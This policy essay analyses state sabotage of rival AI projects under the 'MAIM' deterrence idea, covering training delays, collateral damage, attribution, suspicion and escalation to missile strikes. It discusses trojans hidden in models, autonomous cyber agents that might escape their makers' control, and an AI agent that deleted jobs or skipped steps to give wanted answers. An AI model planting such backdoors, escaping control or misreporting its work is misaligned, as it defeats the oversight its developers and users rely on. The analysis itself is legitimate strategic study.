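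But the institute's later report, as quoted in the Iran Times, gives a reason to take the loss more seriously. Iran may have had the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. It had 9,000 in place and had lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakage, leaving materials for 2,000 to 5,000 more. On those figures, replacing the 1,000 that Stuxnet is thought to have destroyed would have used between a fifth and a half of those materials.

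### Concentrated computing and scarce chips

AI chips could be scarce in the same way, and this is one of the stronger replies to Abecassis. If a state combined the chip blockade that Hendrycks and Khoja describe with an attack that destroyed chips, the developer couldn't replace what it had lost, and the loss would also affect every later training run. But Hendrycks and Khoja give no evidence that a blockade could last for months or years. A blockade would probably also be much more visible than hacking a data centre, and it might cut off the attacker's own chip supply.

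Delaney adds that AI computing is currently very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. This weakens the earlier argument by Delaney and Wildeford about moving a run elsewhere. A company with one enormous cluster and several small ones can't simply transfer its largest run. It could train more slowly on the small clusters, or a government could order a competitor to lend it machines, but either would take time.

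Concentrating computing power in a few data centres makes a long power failure or the destruction of a hall of chips much more damaging, because the company has nowhere else to run the project. It hardly affects recovery from a corrupted file, since copying a checkpoint is easy however few data centres a company has. Hacking is therefore most likely to cause a six-month delay if it ruins a large share of the chips or the power supply at the main site while replacements are hard to get. Such an attack would also be far harder to pass off as an accident.

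### A model that its owner no longer trusts

Sabotage might also work without delaying training. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or a trojan, which is a concealed behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker has chosen. China could also merely claim to have done this. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for sensitive purposes, especially military ones, and would find it harder to turn its lead in AI into dominance over other states.

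Checkpoints offer much less protection against a trojan. A trojan needn't make the model worse at its ordinary tasks, so the measurements that reveal a corrupted run could look normal. The developer might not know whether anyone had tampered with the model, let alone when, and so couldn't tell which checkpoint was clean. It could retrain the model from the beginning, which would take 90 days in the invented example, but that would help only if the training data and software were clean. During an intelligence recursion the problem would spread, because a suspect model would be designing its successors.

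False claims of tampering are easy to make, so a government that could stop a rival's military programme with one would make them often, and the rival would learn to ignore them. To be believed, the attacker would probably have to show some proof of access, which would help the developer find out how the attacker got in. The developer might also have records good enough to rule out tampering.

The owner's reaction is also hard to predict. A general with a choice probably wouldn't put a suspect model in charge of weapons, but a government that believed its rival was about to overtake it might accept the risk. It could also keep the model away from weapons and use it for research whose results people can check, such as a design for a new radar. Military secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check the model itself, and a project racing to finish would have little time for such checks.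 If Delaney is right, covert sabotage could matter even if developers recover quickly from everything they can detect, but only if the target learns of the tampering or at least suspects it.

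## Whether the damage can be kept within limits

A hacker's best chance of delaying a project by six months is to ruin its chips or its power supply, and other people may depend on both. Keeping sabotage "surgical", as Hendrycks wants, requires the attacker to predict what an attack will do. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, counts poor prediction among the reasons why hacking has rarely had broad, lasting effects. He expects AI to change this mainly by easing the shortage of expert hackers. States may therefore be able to launch many more attacks without getting much better at predicting how far the damage from each will spread.

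### Data centres with other customers

In March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Two were in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, as Kahn reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Businesses, banks and government bodies lost services, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and contact centre went down. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reports that millions of people in the Emirates couldn't pay for a taxi, order food or check a bank balance, though that figure is only a rough indication of the scale.

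These were physical attacks, so they are evidence of how many people depend on a few buildings, not of how far a hack would spread. But the outage also grew for reasons that had little to do with explosives. A fire at one site forced the authorities to cut power to a whole cluster of data centres, according to Reuters reporting in Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. AWS designs its services to survive the loss of a single data centre, but EnterpriseAM reports that the failure reached a second group of data centres and made the usual backups ineffective.

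A hack could also shut down more than the attacker intended. If operators in a shared building cut the power to stop malware, as Abecassis expects in the MIRI essay, they would save the chips but cut off all the tenants. The attacker might have planned to disable only one hall, but the operator decides how much to shut down.

A bank's records are normally kept on ordinary servers, not on the chips that train models, so an attack that affects only those chips should not disrupt the bank. Separate networks also limit the damage, as does a second copy of a service in another region. GB News' *Banking app outages hit customers* reports that AWS urged its Middle Eastern customers to move their work elsewhere. Any that had already arranged this were presumably better off. But separate systems in the same building can still fail together if they share cooling and electricity, and customers often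 don't pay for a second site until after they have needed one.

A data center's tenants may also include a military. The US military runs the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, and hasn't disclosed whether Iran's strikes affected that service. An attacker who wanted only to slow a company's research could disable military systems without knowing they were there.

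### Power plants and grids

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, includes power generation and transmission among the possible targets of an attack on AI. If a plant supplies only the data centre and isn't connected to the public grid, an attack on it should harm only the project. But a grid connection is useful, because the data centre can draw on the grid when the plant is down for maintenance, and the plant can sell power the data centre doesn't use.

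Once the plant is connected, its sudden loss is a problem for everyone on that part of the grid. Operators keep other plants in reserve for such failures, so a well-run grid may avoid a blackout. But it may not cope if demand is already high or if several plants share the weakness the attacker used.

An attack on a data centre's cooling alone could also disturb the power grid by making the whole site switch off. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second, so a very large data centre that stops abruptly leaves a surplus of power. Equipment elsewhere may then disconnect to protect itself.

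An attack on a regional grid may harm nearby residents more than the AI project. Many data centres have backup generators, which most homes lack. If the generators can power the training cluster, the training run continues while the town has no electricity.

### Software and models that many firms share

AI companies run much of the same software as other organizations, and they buy network equipment and cooling controls from suppliers with many other customers. An attacker who gets in through a supplier may reach all of that supplier's customers.

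The usual way to limit the damage is to write malware that, like Stuxnet, checks which machine it is on and does nothing if it is the wrong one. This works if the attacker knows exactly what equipment the target has and nobody else has the same equipment, but data centres built largely from standard parts look much alike. Attackers also make mistakes, as the AI agent in the British tests did when it picked the wrong open-source project. NotPetya, malware that Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world, and the 2022 hack of the satellite firm Viasat cut the remote link to thousands of German wind turbines.

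Many firms share the same AI model. Banerjee, who writes about computing policy, describes the integrity of an AI system as freedom from secret changes that could compromise its outputs or behaviour. If a saboteur makes such a change during training and the developer releases the model without noticing, every customer receives the fault. Finding the change before release would confine the harm to the developer, but the saboteur will be trying to hide it. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that Russia or China might sabotage AI systems on which military, industrial or infrastructure projects depend.

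Covertly degrading a model would usually be milder than attacking a power plant, but the damage can still spread beyond the laboratory. Developers would hold back a model that did badly on every test, but they may miss a subtle fault and release a model that is then used in a hospital.

### Precision against coverage

An attacker could avoid much of this damage by choosing a small target, such as one hall of chips that a laboratory uses only for research, but the laboratory can replace those chips with others it already has.

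*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, which models physical strikes on computing, assumes that 37% of the leading laboratory's most advanced computing serves customers. It also assumes that a government whose AI industry had been attacked might give 90% of the country's surviving computing to the leading company, which would use all of it for research. The customers would then lose their service even if the attack itself had not disrupted it.

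Suppose, for example, that a company has 100 equal units of computing, uses 63 for research and 37 for customers, and moves units from customers to research whenever an attacker disables some.

| Research units disabled | Research still running | Customer service still running |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 46% |
| 37 | 100% | 0% |
| 50 | 79% | 0% |
| 63 | 59% | 0% |

Until the attacker has disabled 37 units, the customers bear the whole loss and the research doesn't slow down. Even after losing as many units as it had for research, the company can continue the research at 59% of its former pace. To stop the research, the attacker would have to disable all 100 units, including those that serve customers. Real companies would be slower to switch units and more reluctant to give up their income, so the table exaggerates how well they could protect their research. Still, the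 more interchangeable the chips are, the less an attacker gains by sparing the public.

An attack on a whole country's AI industry faces the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a serious campaign would probably involve several dozen targets. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes of hundreds, and doubts that either country could hit them all without nuclear weapons. Both figures are for physical strikes. One piece of malware could in principle reach dozens of sites, but only if they shared some software or equipment. Other firms would probably use it too, which would make the attack hard to contain.

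The most effective targets in the strike model are the factories that make and package the most advanced chips, which the whole industry shares. There are fewer than about a dozen, and destroying them would probably remove more than 90% of future computing for years. These factories also supply makers of phones and ordinary computers. China would suffer too, because it would have fewer chips to smuggle in. The most extreme option Delaney considers is nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse might set AI back by years. The pulse would reach nearly all the hardware, along with other electronics across much of the United States.

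Abecassis discusses two reasons a state might deliberately go beyond limited sabotage. First, if sabotage only delays a project, the threat of it may be too weak to deter a government that expects to dominate the world, so the attacker would have to threaten things beyond AI. Second, a state might attack harmless AI projects or non-AI assets to force a rival to accept inspections, though Abecassis notes that this seems to have no precedent.

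### Building in remote places

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends putting datacenters in remote places. Delaney adds that they should also be separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage kills fewer people.

Building a data centre far from people limits the harm from a missile, since fewer of them are near the explosion, but it helps much less against a hack. Bank customers in the Gulf lost their apps because their banks used those Amazon data centres, and they would have lost them even if Amazon had built the centres deep in the desert. Malware that spreads through a supplier's update can reach a remote site as quickly as a city office.

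A data centre's remoteness limits the harm from cyber sabotage mainly when it comes with another kind of separation, such as a separate power supply. A site too remote to connect to the public grid will have its own power plant, and an attack on that plant won't cut power to a city. But a remote site at the end of a long transmission line may share its supply with every town along the way. A data centre near a city could also be given a separate supply, which would provide the same protection.

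States that expect attacks may prefer to place possible targets near civilians. Mueller points out that this makes a strike look more likely to escalate, which makes a threat of retaliation more credible. He also lists spare capacity in allied countries as a way to make an AI industry more resilient. To stop a project with such capacity, an attacker would have to damage data centres in a country that might have no part in the dispute.

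### Separating dangerous projects from ordinary services

The other remedy is to keep destabilizing projects separate from ordinary AI. Wildeford and Delaney mention that an agreement to make AI infrastructure more specialized could support MAIM. Separation looks feasible for training a new model, because a large run needs a big block of chips for weeks or months, and OpenAI already keeps its frontier training off the internet.

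Damage is harder to limit when the target is an intelligence recursion, because the copies of a finished model that design its successor run in much the same way as the copies that serve customers. Both can run on the same chips, and an observer who can see only how much electricity the building uses may be unable to tell them apart.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose AI-assisted inspections of data centres and ways to verify where chips are. Inspectors with access to the machines' records could see much more than a spy satellite can. But the operator could assign different work to the same machines the next day, so an attacker would need more or less continuous inspections to know which halls to spare. The inspections would also have to cover the halls of customers, who may have secrets to protect.

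Vaynman and Volpe, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are deeply integrated and often work identically. They want a cartel of leading states and companies to make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example by requiring distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. This might help an attacker avoid some civilian systems, but a civilian system can still be a target under MAIM. A private company could start a recursion with no military purpose, on hardware marked as civilian.

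Even fully separating research chips from the chips that serve customers would protect the public only if the two stayed separate after the first attack. A government that had just lost its main research cluster would have strong reason to seize the customer chips, and an agreement not to do so would be hardest to keep then.

### Harm without limits and harm nobody can measure

Most of the damage described so far has some limit. A blackout ends when engineers restore the power, and burnt-out chips don't damage those in the next building. An attack has no practical limit if it can keep finding new targets and nobody can call it off. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes this danger in AI agents that plan and carry out hacking operations entirely on their own and might escape their makers' control. It recommends that states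 keep non-digital backups for critical infrastructure. An attacker can avoid much of this risk by not using tools that choose their own targets, although a state in a hurry might be tempted to use them.

When an owner suspects a trojan, the saboteur may have changed only one file, but the owner can't be sure of that. Fearon, writing in the same volume as Mueller, argues similarly that a military whose systems may contain intruders can't tell whether a failure is an enemy's work or its own mistake, and so loses confidence in its ability to carry out any complex operation. He thinks this could even be a mild force for peace if both sides have the problem.

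Backups and off switches are of little use against this kind of harm, because nothing is spreading. Even if the attacker told the victim what it had altered, the victim would have little reason to believe the list was complete.

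## What covert, failed or ambiguous attacks tell each side

If a victim can't tell what an attacker changed, it may not be sure it was attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as an advantage of hacking, since the unpredictability of training gives many cyber attacks "cover". But they also write that each side's "readiness to maim must be common knowledge", so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly.

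A government can make its readiness to sabotage AI projects common knowledge, meaning that both sides know of it, know that the other side knows, and so on, while keeping each operation secret. States similarly know that others spy on them without knowing who each spy is. But a laboratory that knows a rival is ready to damage its training runs in ways that look like bad luck has reason to suspect the rival whenever a run goes wrong. Making the threat common knowledge therefore makes it harder to pass off sabotage as an ordinary training failure.

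### What a hidden attack can communicate

If sabotage succeeds and goes undetected, the finished model disappoints and the developer blames its own methods. The attack delays the developer but doesn't discourage it from starting another project, because it doesn't know it was attacked. The developer may even conclude that it needs more chips and order them, which is the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

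A developer that suspects sabotage but can't confirm it learns a little more, but it still doesn't know whether somebody objected to the size of the run, to the use of AI in its research or to a military contract, so it doesn't know what to stop doing. If it confirms an attack, it has to find out who was responsible. Wildeford and Delaney worry that advanced AI could imitate the coding styles and habits of another country's hackers. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments that they were confusing attacks by AI with attacks on AI projects, and that a missile strike is easy to attribute. That is true of missiles, but hackers attacking a training run could use AI to imitate another country just as well as hackers attacking anything else.

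The attacker could avoid some of this by privately telling the other government what it had done and why. Hacking can serve as a warning, and the United States has reportedly tried to use it that way with Russia and Iran. A private message would also spare both governments a public dispute. But the target would then know to look for an intruder, so the attacker would lose its cover with the government it most needed to hide from.

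A target that discovers a failed attack learns that somebody wants to stop the project, how they got in and that they didn't succeed. If the attacker had threatened to make the project fail, that threat is now less credible. But the target may also suspect that it found this intruder by luck and may have missed others.

Defenders who catch an intruder early may not be able to tell whether the hackers came to read files or corrupt them, because both kinds of intrusion can begin in much the same way. Arnold writes in AI Frontiers that botched spy missions almost led to dangerous escalation during the Cold War, when the two superpowers tacitly tolerated some of each other's spying. Under MAIM, a government that finds a foreign spy in its leading laboratory would have to consider that the spy was there to prepare an attack.

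### How far a fault should raise suspicion

Under Bayes' rule, how much a piece of evidence should change a belief depends on how strong the belief was beforehand, called the prior, and on how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false.

The numbers here are invented for illustration. In a given month, a laboratory has a 20% chance of a serious unexplained fault if nobody is sabotaging it and a 60% chance if somebody is. If *p* is the prior suspicion of sabotage, the suspicion after a fault is

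0.6*p* / (0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)).

In quiet times, the laboratory might put the chance of sabotage in a given month at 10% before it sees a fault. Out of 100 such months, it would expect ten with sabotage, six of which have a fault, and 90 without sabotage, 18 of which have a fault. Sabotage would therefore be present in six of the 24 months with a fault, so seeing a fault raises the estimate to 25%. In a crisis, the laboratory might start at 40%. Sabotage would then be present in 24 of the 36 months with a fault, so seeing one raises the estimate to 67%.

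| Suspicion beforehand | After one fault | After faults in two months | After a month without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% | 5% |
| 40% | 67% | 86% | 25% |
| 70% | 88% | 95% | 54% |

The engineers may have found the same evidence in the quiet month and in the crisis. At a 25% chance of sabotage, most people would keep looking for a broken part. At 67%, a government might feel that it had to respond, although one time in three it would be punishing somebody for an accident. The 67% includes sabotage by anyone. If the government thinks its main rival would be behind three quarters of any sabotage, the chance that this rival did it is 50%.

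The column for two faults assumes the faults are independent. If one bad software update caused both, the second is almost no extra evidence of sabotage, but a worried government may still count it as evidence.

How much a fault reveals also depends on how often faults happen without sabotage. If a month without sabotage had a 50% chance of a fault instead of 20%, a fault would raise suspicion during a crisis only from 40% to 44%. Small hardware failures are common in large clusters, so they shouldn't cause much alarm and are useless as a message. An attacker who wants the target to notice has to cause something that rarely happens by itself.

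### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large American organisations had computer failures within about a week. Microsoft's email and other office tools stopped working. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. Three days later, trouble at JPMorgan Chase delayed online transactions at several banks. The day after that, some of Apple's services failed and a classified network at the National Security Agency slowed down.

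ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) lists mundane explanations for the outages: workers replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable had flooded an old aviation system with data, Chase had a software bug, Apple had made an internal update, and the security agency was doing scheduled maintenance. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (2026), Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, notes that by the organisations' own accounts none of the outages was an attack, and attributes them to routine work on live systems.

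Many people still suspected an attack. The timing probably added to the suspicion, because President Trump was about to meet the leaders of China and Russia. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" that hackers or another state were involved in the outages. But according to ABC News' *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (2026), even staunch allies of the president accused the administration of lying or hiding the true cause. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal on a "wave of unproven theories" about hacking, and New York magazine's view that the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence".

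Suspected bots of unknown origin drove nearly a third of the conspiratorial talk about the outages, according to research reported in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026). After an accident, a third country could use the same method to set two others against each other without attacking any computers in either one.

The suspicion had some basis, because real attacks were happening too. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) mentions a breach of an unclassified system at the CIA. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) mentions a security incident involving JPMorgan Chase's customer data, separate from the bank's outage, and somebody who heard about both in the same week could easily have connected them. But failures might also cluster without an attack, because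 organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI tools had found, and hurried patches can cause glitches (Grantham-Philips et al., 2026). Since patching could explain several outages at once, five in a week are much weaker evidence of an attack than five unrelated outages would be.

This is mildly reassuring about how governments would behave under MAIM, since the American administration blamed no foreign state even when a suspicious official could have found a motive. But none of these failures struck a frontier AI project during a race to superintelligence, and engineers could trace them to a cable job or a bug. When a training run produces a mediocre model, there may be no faulty part to find. The government would also find it harder to calm a doubting public by publishing the laboratory's records, because they would show rivals what the project was doing.

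A laboratory now also has to consider its own AI agents as a possible cause of a failure. When an agent at Anthropic deleted a large number of jobs, the company couldn't check what the agent had intended. Goldstein warns that an agent will skip an important step to give the answer someone asked for. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether an agent was responsible either. In February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Outage news and trends*, Amazon Web Services denied a report that its AI coding tool had caused an outage in China two months earlier.

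If agents doubled the chance of a serious unexplained fault in a month without sabotage, from 20% to 40%, a fault in the crisis example would raise the suspicion of sabotage to 50% instead of 67%. Agents should therefore make a government slower to blame its rival, but it is less clear that they would, because deleted jobs and switched-off permission checks look much more like the work of an intruder than a burnt-out cable does. An attacker might also hope that the victim would blame an agent, which would give the attacker more cover and make the attack even less of a warning.

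### What the attacker can tell

The unpredictability of training also makes it hard for the attacker to tell whether its sabotage worked. If a rival laboratory releases no new model for six months, the sabotage may have succeeded, the research may have gone badly, or the laboratory may be keeping a good model to itself. When Anthropic delayed its pretraining run, any foreign agency that had been trying to damage the company's training would have had to wonder whether it had caused the delay, though nothing suggests that Amodei was hiding an incident.

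The target may also mislead the attacker on purpose. A developer that finds the sabotage and quietly repairs the damage can let the attacker keep believing the attack worked. Arnold expects racing states to spread false information that understates their progress, because appearing to lag protects them from sabotage. Pretending to be still damaged by an earlier attack would protect them in the same way.

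In another invented example, the attacker starts with even odds that its attack worked. The chance that no new model appears for six months is 70% if the attack worked and 40% if it failed. If none appears, the attacker should be 64% confident of success, which leaves a 36% chance that the rival is advancing undisturbed. If the attacker stops there, it may be overtaken. If it attacks again, it risks discovery, even though the rival's project may already be ruined. It could also turn to more violent means.

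A good spy inside the laboratory would reduce this uncertainty. But a developer that discovers the sabotage will also look for spies, so the attacker may lose its source just when it most needs to know how the developer is reacting.

### What rivals can see of AI progress

Before it attacks, a state has to judge how close its rival is to superintelligence, and Arnold's critique is about that judgement. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, because large data centres show up in satellite pictures and chips can be traced through orders and shipments. Arnold argues that progress may depend just as much on new algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning more from less data, which an outsider can't photograph.

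One example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised markets and governments in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent considerably less than American companies did on their frontier models and needed much less infrastructure, partly because it had better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Anyone who judged Chinese AI by counting chips would have underestimated the company.

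A state can overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that China was surging ahead and start sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new architecture until it was too late to respond. Arnold thinks a frightened government would regard missing a real breakthrough as the far worse mistake and might attack on weak evidence. A rival that understands this has a reason to attack first, especially if it suspects that the other side is close to a breakthrough.

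Rapid AI progress would make the judgement harder. In the fastest scenarios that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014, the transition to superintelligence takes minutes, hours or days, less time than an intelligence service would need to understand what it had seen. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections the recursion takes months to years.

Spies also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, plus several in allied European countries, some of them with many sites. American spies have fewer leading firms to follow in China, but Arnold expects those firms to be harder to infiltrate, because they have close ties to a government they must help on request. Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, though, so anyone can examine them. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that AI-assisted inspections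 will eventually help when development is less centralised, but Arnold objects that the tools may not exist until AI has already passed the dangerous thresholds.

DeepSeek is good evidence that outsiders can misjudge how efficiently a company uses its chips. It is weaker evidence that a state could hide an intelligence recursion, which would probably keep a very large number of chips busy. Chips and data centres are therefore better indicators of MAIM's red line than of AI progress in general. They would show that a state was able to run a recursion, but a rival would need a human source or surveillance tool inside the project to find out whether it was running one.

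A well-placed spy can report what is happening, but the spy's government still has to decide what it means. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that shares these doubts might read an accurate report about an American recursion and do nothing.

Poor observation also undermines an attack as a warning that the target has crossed a line on superintelligence. In Arnold's example, China knows that it has only been building a cloud service. If its data centres then fail and it suspects the United States, it will look for another motive and may decide that Washington is preparing for war.

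### Whether deterrence needs to know who attacked

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would drive states towards early or mistaken escalation in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce the danger through talks, verification and clearer escalation ladders. They are right that MAIM doesn't create the uncertainty, but it does encourage states to prepare attacks and to expect them from others, which raises the prior suspicion in the crisis example. Inspections and talks could lower it again, but inspections need the rival's consent. A government can prepare cyber attacks without anyone's agreement, so suspicion may well rise before inspections can reduce it.

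Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the complaint that cyber attacks are hard to attribute by arguing that MAIM works by pre-emption. Nuclear retaliation has to hit the right country, but sabotage only has to stop an AI project, and the risk of losing the project can deter a developer whoever the saboteur might be. This is a reasonable answer, but it requires developers to believe that sabotage happens. If every act of sabotage passes for an ordinary fault, they will have to believe in the danger without seeing evidence of it.

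They also argue that ambiguity can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has seemed willing to test that threshold. Delaney similarly points out that NATO countries don't say exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before they shot it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they never would. In both examples only the threshold is vague. If NATO shot down a jet, Russia would know that it had happened and who had done it. Covert sabotage makes the response vague too, because the target may not know that it was attacked or by whom.

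Their last reply covers the worst case, in which all other communication has failed to give the states a shared idea of what is unacceptable. Then, they write, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". It is hard to see how an attack can convey that message if the target doesn't know who launched it, so the reply has to be tested against what they say about attribution.

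If sabotage looks like an ordinary fault, the target receives no message. If the attacker openly claims the attack, the target receives the message but also knows who attacked, so the argument that attribution doesn't matter is no longer needed. An obvious attack that nobody claims is more promising. Suppose that all the major powers have declared an intelligence recursion unacceptable. A laboratory starts one, and two days later somebody visibly sabotages its cooling. The laboratory can guess which line it has crossed without knowing who sabotaged it.

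So the two replies can hold for the same attack if the target already knows the line and the timing leaves only one plausible reason. But Hendrycks and Khoja want escalation to convey the message when states have not agreed on a line, and that is when an anonymous attack would be hardest to interpret. The laboratory also wouldn't know whom to negotiate with. If it stopped the recursion, it would have no promise that the attacks would end, and it might take the next ordinary fault as proof that giving in had been pointless.

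Hendrycks and Khoja don't say that a single attack must both cause delay and give a warning, so a state could use hidden attacks for delay and open ones for warnings. But covert sabotage is the lowest rung on their escalation ladder that does damage, and if it is used only for delay, it gives no warning.

### Whether gradual escalation can reveal a red line

Delaney gives the best argument for starting with low-level attacks. Even if nobody has agreed on red lines, a state can show where its own are by escalating in steps. China would probably start with cyber attacks and small-scale sabotage rather than a nuclear attack on American power plants. Escalating gradually would leave time to negotiate and show that China was serious. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might dismiss another verbal threat as a bluff.

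Sabotage could help against what Delaney calls salami-slicing, in which a country expands its computing and training runs so gradually that it never crosses an obvious line. Attacks that grew more severe as the project grew could show the country that its rival was losing patience, but only if they were distinct enough for the country to connect them with its own expansion.

The target also has to notice each step. Suppose an attacker spoils a training run in January, corrupts some data in March and shuts down a cooling system in May. The attacker regards May as the third step, taken after the target ignored the first two. But the target blamed the January failure on a bad idea and the March failure on a careless engineer, so it thinks the attacker began by disabling a data centre. It may then go back through two years of records and blame the attacker for every fault in them, including real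 accidents.

Delaney's steps would be easier to follow if they began with a small attack that the developer couldn't mistake for a fault and a private explanation of what provoked it. But the developer would then start searching for the attacker's hackers the same day.

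## How a failed cyber attack could lead to physical strikes

A developer that discovers an intrusion and starts searching for hackers may soon close whatever access they have left. The attacker then has to decide whether to try again, give up or use more force. It may turn to missiles because it can no longer hack the project and believes it has little time left to stop it. The same intrusion could also lead the target to escalate first, by retaliating for an attack it considers grave.

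### Running out of cyber options

Discovery usually costs hackers some of their access. To see how much this could matter, suppose that a first attempt to stop a project has a 30% chance of success and that the target discovers every failure. Each discovery halves the chance of the next attempt, to 15%, then 7.5% and so on. These numbers are only illustrative. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is

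1 − (0.70 × 0.85 × 0.925) ≈ 45%.

| Attempt | Chance that it succeeds | Chance of success by then | Chance that a later attempt succeeds if all so far have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 15% | 41% | 14% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 45% | 7% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 47% | 4% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 48% | 2% |

The total chance of success levels off at about 49%, however long the attacker keeps trying. The last column is probably the most important for a government in a crisis. Hacking still has a 27% chance of eventually working after one failure, but only 7% after three. At that point, a government that thinks its survival is at stake will start asking its generals for other options.

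A better first attempt helps, though less than one might expect. If it has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 67% with three attempts and 71% with unlimited attempts. The effect of discovery on later attempts makes a larger difference. If every attempt kept a 30% chance despite discovery, five attempts would give 83%. An agency with several independent ways in would fall somewhere between this case and the one where discovery hurts every later attempt.

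The attacker may not have time for many attempts. If each takes two months to prepare, carry out and assess, a six-month intelligence recursion allows three. Abecassis notes that some people think a recursion could go too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. The attacker also can't wait until the last moment because, as Mazarr points out, a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the attack. A government that wants to keep the option of a missile strike would therefore have to decide whether to launch one while its latest hack might still be working.

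An attacker that doubts hacking will work might skip it and start with a missile strike. A failed hack warns the target, which can then copy its checkpoints to other sites and move air defences to the main one. The attacker therefore has a reason to fire its missiles while the target is unprepared.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with the American effort to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, which is the closest thing to a real case of escalation from cyber attack to physical strikes. The Stuxnet cyber attack slowed Iran's enrichment at best, and in June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites, including Natanz, the plant Stuxnet had infected. But some 15 years separated the two attacks, and for part of that time a negotiated agreement limited Iran's enrichment, until the United States withdrew from it in 2018. Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. In an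 AI race, the attacker might find within a few months that sabotage had not done enough, and face a rival that does have nuclear weapons. The shorter timescale would leave much less time for an agreement, but the rival's weapons would give the attacker a much stronger reason to avoid physical strikes.

### Whether high stakes justify every rung

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage rival projects because their own survival may depend on it. If a state hacks for that reason, the reason remains when the hacking fails. A state with good enough reason to hack therefore seems to have good enough reason to fire missiles as well.

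In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that states might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if the rival's leading AIs were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, which is roughly what the MAIM proposal calls a recursion.

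But the argument looks only at what the attacker could lose by doing nothing. The risk of war also rises from rung to rung. A rough test is that an attack is worth its risk if

*s* × *p* × *D* > *e* × *W*.

Here *s* is the chance that the attack stops the project and *p* is the chance that the project would otherwise let the rival dominate. *D* is how bad domination would be, *e* is the chance that the attack starts a major war, and *W* is how bad that war would be. Suppose, again only for illustration, that hacking has a 30% chance of stopping the project and a 1% chance of starting a war, while a missile strike has an 80% chance of stopping it and a 20% chance of starting a war. The last two columns show how bad domination would have to be, compared with a major war, for each kind of attack to be worthwhile.

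| Chance that the project would bring domination | Threshold for hacking | Threshold for missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% as bad as war | 250% as bad as war |
| 25% | 13% | 100% |
| 50% | 7% | 50% |
| 90% | 4% | 28% |

In every row, a wide range of stakes justifies hacking but not missiles. A government that puts the chance of domination at 25% and considers domination half as bad as a nuclear war should hack, and should give up if the hacking fails. But if it raises its estimate to 90% during the crisis, it should fire. Hacking and missiles are therefore separate decisions, but the government may be much more frightened when it makes the second.

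Fear of war is the most obvious thing that could stop escalation from a cyber attack to physical strikes. Wildeford and Delaney think that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. The Cuban missile crisis partly supports this. President Kennedy risked nuclear war, but he chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that some of his advisers wanted.

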